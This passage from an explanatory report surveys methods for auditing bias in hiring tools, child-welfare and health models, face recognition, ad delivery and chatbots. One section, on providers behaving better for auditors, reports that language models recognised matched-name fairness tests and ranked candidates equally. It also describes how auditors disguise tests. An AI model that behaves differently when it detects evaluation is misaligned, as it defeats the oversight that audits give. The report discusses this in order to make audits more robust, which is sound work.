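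The researchers' simulation provides better evidence. They asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was unsuitable for every job by the models' criteria. In a second simulation, people applying to a wider range of related positions needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. An audit that only compares groups would miss this harm because it can affect people from any group.

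### Seven stages at a public job agency

In many hiring processes, people make important decisions before and after the software does. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits such a process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with vacancies. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. It was part of FINDHR, the EU-funded project that also developed the encrypted method of measuring bias.

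The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns the vacancy to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The agency sends the shortlist to the employer, who interviews candidates and makes the final decision.

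A gap could start at any of these stages, but the agency recorded little about them. It did not record search terms or the reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The gaps in shortlisting rates were larger.

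| Type of vacancy or candidate | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for better-paid and full-time ones. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average. They paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors, so the gap was not simply due to women and men working in different sectors.

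Men's and women's shortlisting rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, even without any breakdown by salary or age. Galdón-Clavell contrasts unequal shortlisting with equal hiring to argue that overall figures hide gaps. This is only partly right, because the two sets of figures come from different stages. The agency also does not systematically find out whom employers hire, so its hiring figures are weak evidence that the outcome was equal.

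The records contain no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them while preparing the data. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, so the records do not show a general bias against older people. The gap between men and women was smallest among candidates aged 16 to 25 and largest among those aged 46 to 55, but it did not grow steadily with age.

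Analysts shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of candidates from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. The impact ratios relative to Spanish candidates are 0.56 and 0.63, well below 0.8. Galdón-Clavell considers this only an indication of a problem, because 14.5% of records lack a country of origin and none contain language skills. The figures for candidates from outside the EU also need checking. The paper reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of this group of 242 to employers, but even one person would be 0.4% of the group.

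Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men. Only 285 records were for non-binary candidates, and about ten of those were shortlisted. This is strong evidence of a gap, but the sample is too small to estimate its size precisely.

### Change from 2017 to 2022

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. An auditor who looked only at 2022 might therefore have missed the serious problem in the 2017 records. The paper mentions no new model or deliberate correction that would explain the change.

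Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. If women's relative chances had stayed the same, this halving would also have halved the gap, to about 3.3 percentage points. The gap fell further, so women's relative chances improved. The improvement may have come from analysts' decisions or from a change in who registered and which jobs employers advertised.

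Auditors who combine five years of records can report a gap that has largely closed or miss one that has just opened. Reporting each year separately avoids this but leaves less data for small groups. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic independent audits. Much of the data that continuous monitoring needs belongs to the deployer, which sees searches and shortlists that the provider may never receive.

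### What the Barcelona records cannot show

The Barcelona records contain candidates' education levels but not their specific qualifications, skills or work experience. Without these, auditors cannot tell whether analysts treated equally qualified men and women differently.

Suppose 30% of the men and 20% of the women matched to mid-salary jobs have the experience employers ask for, and analysts shortlist 25% of experienced candidates and 3% of the others, regardless of sex. The shortlisting rates would then be 9.6% for men and 7.4% for women, almost the same as the real figures. But the real figures could also arise if men and women were equally experienced and analysts favoured men. The records fit both explanations, which call for different remedies.

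Using education as a proxy for qualifications gives a puzzling result, because analysts shortlisted people with higher education about 40% less often than those who had only finished secondary school. Many of the vacancies may have been entry-level jobs, or analysts may have avoided overqualified people. Women are more likely than men to be in most of the higher education categories, so either situation would reduce their chances of being shortlisted even if analysts ignored sex.

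Even with better data on qualifications, auditors would have to check whether employers ask for more experience than the job requires. If they do, and men have more experience, the requirement may be indirect discrimination. Sex was also missing from 24% of records. To separate the analysts' decisions from the platform's, auditors would need to know which search terms and filters the analysts used.

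### A label that measures the wrong thing

Even complete records can mislead auditors if the label differs from what the system is supposed to find. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

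The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needing more help. An auditor who compares predicted costs with actual costs will find no error. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' health instead.

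The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tested a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, based on the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

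In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal. Such a record would make the choice visible, but cost can look like a sensible measure of need until someone compares it with patients' health. Auditors therefore also need a second measure of the outcome.

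### A child-welfare model that left out indigenous status

A similar problem arose in a Latin American country that used a model to identify children at risk of having their rights violated. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of the model without naming the country. The model used 280 variables from seven government sources, and its data covered 3.9 million children. Each month, local offices in pilot areas received a list of the children with the highest scores.

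The developers tested five possible labels and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict this best. But many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme. The programme may have no places, a judge may decide against separation, or the agency may never hear of the case. The model therefore found children who resembled the agency's past cases, not necessarily those in most danger.

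The developers reported a score of 0.94 for the model's ability to rank children by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Despite the high score, most of the children flagged would not enter a separation programme, because only about 3 children in 1,000 did. At the threshold used for alerts, the model found 73% of those children. If alerts went to the top 5% of children, as intended, the system would flag 50 out of 1,000, and about two of them would later enter a programme.

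The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but the model still gave indigenous children higher risk scores. The auditors put indigenous children's relative risk at 1.0, compared with 0.78 for other children. The model's other variables probably acted as proxies for indigenous status. For example, predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Leaving out indigenous status mainly made the gap harder to monitor, so the auditors recommended recording that status for evaluation only.

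A higher average score does not prove that the model overestimated the risk to indigenous children. They may have entered separation programmes more often, either because they faced more hardship or because officials were quicker to remove them. The effect of a high score depends on what the local office does next, since a family may welcome extra support but fear an investigation that could lead to separation.

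The model can also fail a group by giving it low scores. It predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children. Many migrant children had no national identification number and were probably underrepresented in the data, so their low scores may reflect missing records. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children whose parents' information was missing, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

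### Outcomes that nobody observes

Organisations usually learn outcomes only for the people they accept or investigate. A lender, for example, sees whether its borrowers repay but cannot know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Selective labels can make a system appear to treat two groups the same when it doesn't. Suppose a welfare agency scores 1,000 claims from each of two groups and flags 160 in each. Inspectors find errors in 120 of the flagged claims in each group, so precision is 75% for both. Nobody checks the other 840 claims in each group, which contain 84 errors in the first group and 21 in the second.

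| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in flagged claims | 120 | 120 |
| Errors in claims that nobody checked | 84 | 21 |
| True positive rate | 120/204 = 59% | 120/141 = 85% |

People in the second group who make an error are much more likely to be caught, but the agency's records don't show this. Retraining the model on those records could increase the disparity. If the agency rarely investigates a certain kind of claimant, it will find few errors among them, and the retrained model may learn that they seldom make any.

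The most direct solution is to check a random sample of the claims that the system passed. If the agency in the example checked 200 from each group, it could expect to find about 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, enough to detect the difference. However, it would have to investigate 400 people whom the system had given no reason to suspect.

Employers can also learn about people they would normally reject by randomizing some decisions. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a company where an algorithm randomly overrode experienced screeners' decisions about whom to interview, which let the company observe candidates the screeners would have turned down. The algorithm's candidates did better than the screeners' on nearly every measure of productivity. But this method provides no information about people both the screeners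 and the algorithm would reject.

Random checks are much harder to justify in child welfare, where an investigation can frighten a family and a missed case can leave a child in danger. Children who suffer harm without coming to the agency's attention are missing from the label and from any error rate auditors calculate from it.

A system in use can also change the outcomes that auditors later use to judge it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals that a patient may be deteriorating. Its label is death in hospital, so a warning counts as correct only if the patient dies there. Among patients aged 18 to 39, precision was 68% for men and 39% for women. Part of this gap could be misleading, because if staff respond to a correct warning and save the patient, that warning counts as a false alarm. Auditors would need a record of what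 staff did after each alert to tell a rescue from a mistaken warning.

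## What can an auditor learn by testing a system from outside?

An auditor with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs, can still find out whether a person's apparent sex or ethnic origin changes a system's decision. The auditor writes the applications and decides how qualified each applicant is, so the test can show whether the system treats equally qualified men and women differently. The Barcelona records could not show this about the analysts. However, the test only shows how the system treats the test cases, and real applicants may be different.

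### The matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the results. Economists first used the method on employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment at 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

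A recruiter would notice two identical CVs, so researchers usually send employers different CVs of similar quality and assign the names at random. With software, an auditor can submit the same CV twice and change only the name. If the job and the instructions also stay the same, any difference in the results must come from the name or from randomness in the system. The auditor can measure the randomness by submitting the same version several times.

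Auditors can easily vary something else by accident. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a staffing firm, warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a language model asked to write both versions of a CV may also change how qualified the applicant seems. They write a neutral CV first and add the signal separately. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a similar mistake in one of their own checks. Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when the researchers reworded the question, but the groups had received different applications. On the same applications, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points.

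### A worked example with a pass mark

Suppose a tool scores CVs from 0 to 100 and forwards those that score at least 70. An auditor submits each of five CVs under two names, and every CV scores 2 points lower under the second name.

| CV | Score with first name | Score with second name | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 86 | Forwarded both times |
| 2 | 74 | 72 | Forwarded both times |
| 3 | 71 | 69 | Forwarded only with the first name |
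| 4 | 65 | 63 | Rejected both times |
| 5 | 52 | 50 | Rejected both times |

The name changes the decision only for CV 3, whose score is close to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80, the name would change no decisions. The auditor therefore needs to know the deployer's pass mark as well as the difference in scores.

A small average difference in scores can matter if many applicants are near the pass mark. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. Black men scored only 0.3 points lower than comparable white men. If the pass mark were 80, which about 35% of all candidates reached, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than comparable white men.

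Pairs also make small gaps easier to detect. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 CVs under both names. The tool forwards 300 under both names, rejects 640 under both, forwards 45 only under the first name, and forwards 15 only under the second. The selection rates are 34.5% and 31.5%. If these rates came from two separate groups of 1,000 people, the z-test would give 1.4, which is not significant. McNemar's test uses only the 60 CVs whose result changed with the name, because the other 940 don't show which name the tool favours. If the tool favours neither, the 60 should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 45 to 15 less than once in 1,000 tests.

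### Do language models discriminate when they screen CVs?

Researchers have run many matched-pair tests on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with conflicting results. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to invite candidates for a phone interview, using 24,024 Black–white pairs per model and real US job adverts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details about the employer to their tests. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models current in 2026.

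| Study | Models | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score the CV (pass mark of 80) | Compared with white men, Black men 1.4 points less likely to pass, white women 1.4 and Black women 1.7 points more likely |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Invite or reject | White names favoured by 2.12 points, men by 1.92 |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Invite or reject | No clear gap, or Black names favoured by up to 3.01 points and women by up to 5.80 |
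| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models | Invite or reject, with employer details | Black and female candidates favoured, by up to 12 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | Estimate a salary | Men's estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | Rate, decide or rank | No gap significant after correction for multiple tests |

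One explanation is that newer models behave differently. In Gao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white names, the later GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. They suggest that developers' training of models to behave well first overcorrected the bias and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023.

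An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a score and found that it favoured women, while Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no and found the opposite. The model's age cannot explain this difference. Results for GPT-4o-mini also vary with the task. In *FAIRE* (2025), it gave women a better average rank than men (1.25 against 1.75, where 1 is best), but in Keita and colleagues' study it estimated salaries $899 higher for men. Results also differed between models on the same task in *FAIRE*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked men higher.

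The signals that tests use also differ. Keita and colleagues changed the candidate's name, title and pronouns, and also the descriptions. A woman might be "empathetic" and a man "decisive", because people often describe women and men in such terms. When both versions had the same descriptions, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Part of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions.

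Details about the employer can also create a bias that a simpler test misses. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and the gaps nearly disappeared in a simple test. When they added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking three commercial models to explain their reasoning removed the bias, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help the researchers find the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or sex, its reasoning mentioned neither.

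Some recent studies have found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found a gap of 0.2 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions, small enough to be due to chance. To test their method, they planted artificial disparities in the data, and it reliably detected the larger ones. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pavlopoulos that found almost no effect of race or sex in 30,384 evaluations, apart from small effects with some models and contexts. But Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and Karvonen and Marks found little bias under similarly simple conditions. An employer therefore cannot rely on such a result for its own tool, and should test the exact model, instructions and pass mark it uses.

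Language and country may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese context and found that women scored 0.162 points higher on average. The difference was clear in four models but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

An average gap can also hide how often a name changes the result. In Gao and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but it treated the two candidates differently in 15% of pairs, sometimes favouring one name and sometimes the other. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in nearly a million CV summaries. Average differences between names were tiny, but in a few summaries the assessment of the same CV changed considerably with the name. When the researchers used these summaries in simulated hiring, decisions became less stable without consistently favouring any group.

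### Face recognition by skin type, sex and country of birth

Auditors can't change only the skin colour or sex of a real face, so they usually test face analysis systems on photographs of many different people, and the results depend on which photographs they use. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that two common benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other), so a system could score well overall while failing on darker skin.

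Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, and reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Averaging errors separately by sex and by skin type would have hidden part of this gap.

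Those systems guessed a person's sex, while face recognition checks whether two photographs show the same person. The US standards institute NIST tests recognition algorithms on photographs that developers cannot see. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June (Grother, 2026), reports large gains in accuracy but lists demographic differences among the remaining problems. For one algorithm, NIST compared photographs of different men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men from Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs from Ghana, about 15 times the rate for Poland.

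Both rates are low for a single comparison, such as checking a traveller against a passport, but searching a database involves many comparisons. If a search compared a man's photograph one by one with photographs of 1,000 other men from his country, it would produce on average 0.04 false matches for a Polish man and 0.65 for a Ghanaian man at these rates. Some search algorithms work differently, so auditors need to test searches separately.

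According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches can occur even with excellent photographs, for instance because a group was underrepresented in the training data. Failures to match photographs of the same person depend more on the photographs, and can result from poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. A deployer can fix the lighting but usually needs a better algorithm or a stricter threshold to reduce false matches. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that algorithms differed widely and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

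The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition system that police forces used to search for suspects among custody photographs. At a lower setting, the false positive rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Police forces partly chose the setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces objected to a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects.

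The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. That is encouraging, but how much the result shows depends on how small a gap the test could detect. False matches can have serious consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to them by March 2026.

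### Who sees a job advert on Facebook?

Auditors can also test a platform by using it as a customer would. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex, then checked who saw them. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers but 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Other investigators found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

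This design keeps the targeting fixed and changes the job. If Facebook had shown both adverts to a cross-section of its users, women would have made up a similar share of both audiences. The test shows that the gap arises in the delivery of the adverts, after the employer has chosen not to target by sex. It can't show how much of the gap comes from the advert's words and pictures, from users' earlier clicks or from competition with other advertisers.

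In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It argued that it uses algorithms to try to reach the people most interested in an advert, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one.

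The gap may be profitable for the reason Meta gives, but it can still do harm. A woman who wants to be a mechanic cannot choose to see an advert that Facebook shows mostly to men, whereas anyone can buy a sports magazine and see the adverts in it. Predictions based on past behaviour may also keep women out of jobs that few women have done before.

### Choosing each question from the last answer

Active auditing reduces the number of queries an auditor needs by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose a tool rejects applicants whose longest career break exceeds some limit between 0 and 63 months, and the auditor suspects a stricter limit for women. The auditor first submits a woman's CV with a 32-month break. If the tool rejects it, the limit is below 32 months, so the auditor tries 16 next. Each answer halves the range, so six queries are enough to find the exact limit. After six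 more queries with men's CVs, the auditor can apply both limits to a large set of real career histories and calculate how many people of each sex the tool would reject.

This shortcut assumes that the tool uses a single limit for each sex. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) develop a method for more complicated systems. The auditor starts with a pool of realistic profiles and assumes that the system belongs to a broad family of models. The auditor then learns how the system's decisions differ between groups, without reconstructing the whole model. This also helps protect the provider, since an auditor who could reconstruct the model could copy it.

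The auditor chooses a margin of error and a probability, and the method guarantees that, with enough queries, its estimate will fall within that margin of the true value with that probability. The guarantee covers the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups in the population that the pool represents. It does not cover gaps in error rates or show whether a gap is justified. It also does not apply to the system in use if the pool leaves out older applicants or the provider updates the system after the audit.

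### Could a provider behave better for the auditor?

A provider could give auditors better results than it gives the public, much as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. The provider might recognise an auditor's account or a series of nearly identical CVs and apply different rules to them. It could also supply a special version for the audit or tune its system to a well-known test.

Some language models recognise tests without any help. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards to say in their own words what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed, so the equal ranks do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. But such an obvious test reveals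 little about how a model would choose between candidates of different quality.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the four applications and balanced it across groups over many requests, so that no single request looked like a test. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions then mentioned fairness or bias. Auditors can also use ordinary accounts, submit the two versions of a CV weeks apart and, as NIST does, keep their test data secret. If they have access to the provider's records, they can check whether real applicants received similar treatment. A provider could be required to keep a fixed copy of the version it used, so that an inspector can repeat the queries later.

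Ajarra and Basu extend their guarantee to providers that alter some answers to hide a gap. The auditor then needs more queries, and the probability that the provider corrupts any given answer must stay below one half. A provider that falsifies most of its answers can still defeat the method, so auditors also need evidence other than the provider's answers.

### What matched pairs leave out

A name can suggest a person's social class, education or citizenship as well as their ethnic origin. If the typically Black names in a test are also more common in poor families, a lower score for those names could reflect prejudice about race, class or both. Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result, but it does not separate the effects of race and class. Other signals have the same problem. For example, Karvonen and Marks used membership of alumni groups at historically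 Black colleges, which may also suggest a college's prestige or region.

The system may not interpret the signal as the auditor intended, either. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models nearly always identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions of a CV, but recognised only 8% of the white versions as white and mostly answered that they could not tell. Some comparisons between Black and white candidates may therefore compare Black candidates with candidates whose origin the model could not identify.

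Invented applicants may also differ from real ones. An and colleagues used standardised CVs for entry-level jobs and warn that their results may not apply to skilled or management positions. Real CVs contain gaps, unusual careers and personal writing styles that a tool might treat differently. Using real CVs makes a test more realistic, but they may contain clues that contradict the name the auditor substitutes.

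A perfect matched-pair test still cannot show how a system affects the whole pool of applicants. Suppose a tool ignores names but rejects everyone with a long career break. It will treat both versions of every CV identically, so the test finds no gap. Now suppose 30% of women and 10% of men who apply have had such a break, and the tool forwards half of the remaining applicants in each group. It then forwards 35% of all women and 45% of all men, an impact ratio of 0.78. The auditor needs data on real applicants to find this gap, and evidence about the job to judge whether the rule is justified.

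## How is fairness measured in chatbots with many uses?

Auditors of general-purpose chatbots mostly compare what a chatbot writes for or about different groups, because chatbots usually don't make decisions that can be counted. Auditors ask questions that invite a stereotype, send the same request under different names, or give the chatbot realistic tasks and rate the results. A model that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

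### Why the usual measures break down

Selection rates can be calculated only for yes-or-no decisions, and error rates also require a correct answer to compare each decision with. When a user asks a chatbot for a bedtime story or advice on changing careers, many different responses could be good. The chatbot may also respond differently each time it receives the same request.

The uses of a chatbot vary too much for one average to measure fairness in all of them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers who plan lessons with a model use it very differently from programmers, and that some tasks lead to more bad answers than others. If a chatbot stereotypes people mainly in stories, and teachers ask for stories more often than programmers do, an average across all users will understate the problem for teachers and overstate it for programmers.

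*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against applying fixed targets, such as the four-fifths rule, to general-purpose models. It recommends disclosing how a system is put together and used, and testing it under different designs and inputs, so that people who know the context can act on the results.

A chatbot may also treat its own users unfairly. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) argue in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. They call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness". CV-screening experiments measure how a model treats the people it judges, so they cannot show whether the model gives female users worse career advice than male users.

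Auditors use four main designs:

| Design | Example item | What auditors compare |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype question | A boy and a girl took a maths test. Who did badly? | How often the model picks the stereotyped answer |
| Same request, different names | "Suggest a career for me", from Ashley and from Brian | The two answers |
| Rated long answer | "Describe a cleaner's typical day" | Scores for stereotyping |
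| Realistic task | A bedtime story about a child who becomes a plumber | The share of stories about boys and about girls |

### Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes

The best-known set of stereotype questions is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each question comes in two versions. In the maths example, the first version doesn't include the girl's and boy's results, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell who did badly. The second adds that the girl got full marks and the boy failed. If a model still answers "the girl", its answer follows the stereotype despite the stated results.

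Suppose that on 100 questions of the first kind, a model answers "can't tell" 90 times, picks the stereotyped person 8 times, and picks the other person twice. Its bias score is 8% minus 2%, or 6%. A model that always answers "can't tell" would score a perfect zero, so auditors also have to check its accuracy on the second kind.

Some older tests compare probabilities instead of answers. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes one, CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model rates "are alcoholics" as more probable after "people who live in trailer parks" than after "people who live in mansions". An auditor with black-box access often can't run such a test, because many commercial chatbots return only text.

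Stereotype tests also depend heavily on who writes them. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), a review of bias tests, found that in 66% of them the researchers had written the prompts themselves or borrowed them from other researchers. Few had asked anyone else to check the prompts. Researchers also disagreed about whether a stereotype is any common belief about a group or only a negative one. "Women are caring" is a stereotype only under the first definition, so two tests can give the same model different results without either containing a mistake.

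### OpenAI's test with users' names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT answered users differently depending on their names. ChatGPT could get a name from an earlier conversation or from a profile the user had written. When the study appeared in October 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers collected 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent between late 2023 and January 2024, and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a CV. They then had six models answer requests as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. They used only the first message of each chat, because later messages depend on the chatbot's first reply.

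A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias because a chatbot's answers also vary by chance. One request in the study asked for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to the rest. If auditors pair a random answer to a woman with a random answer to a man, 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) fit the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, and 16% (0.4 × 0.4) reverse it. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, giving a net rate of 20% in this example. If both sexes received half of each project type, both rates would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

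Across a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. The overall average doesn't show these differences. If stories made up 5% of chats and no other task produced any stereotypes, a 2% rate for stories would be only 0.1% overall.

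The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers, such as their accuracy or clarity. They also tested versions of four models from before the final stage of training, which steers a model towards preferred answers. The biases in these versions were roughly 3 to 12 times as large, which suggests that this training reduces stereotyping.

However, small changes in the set-up had large effects. Changing "5" to "some" in the request for ECE projects removed the difference between the names. Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's profile, so an auditor has to test the feature that people use.

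A name test, like a matched-pair test of a hiring tool, misses the effect of other differences between groups, such as what women and men ask about and how they write. Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because the chats are private, but the researchers explain how to run the same kind of test on other requests.

### Using one model to rate another

There were millions of answers, too many for people to read, so Eloundou and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to rate them. GPT-4o was given a request and two answers, and had to choose one of three options: it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, it would be a harmful stereotype to do the reverse, or neither would be a harmful stereotype.

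The researchers did not show the rating model which answer had gone to whom. In an earlier version they did, and the model rated nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels, it often rated the swapped pair as a harmful stereotype too, which contradicted its first rating. They also had the model rate each pair twice, once in each order, because a model may favour whichever answer comes first.

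To check the ratings, the researchers gave similar instructions to people recruited online. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used answers to publicly available requests. The table shows how closely two rater models matched people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Stereotypes about | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
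| Asian and white people | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and white people | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and white people | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's ratings are fairly trustworthy for gender but not for Hispanic names. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that raters from other companies did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. Most of the table supports this, but Meta's Llama agreed with people much more on Hispanic names. Part of that difference may be luck because the sample was small, but it is a good reason to use more than one rater.

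The rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. A rater that reported exactly twice as many stereotypes as people do would correlate perfectly with them. The researchers also picked the 50 pairs for the gender check to cover the whole range of ratings, from clear stereotypes to clear reversals. In real chats, most pairs differ very little, and agreement on those is harder.

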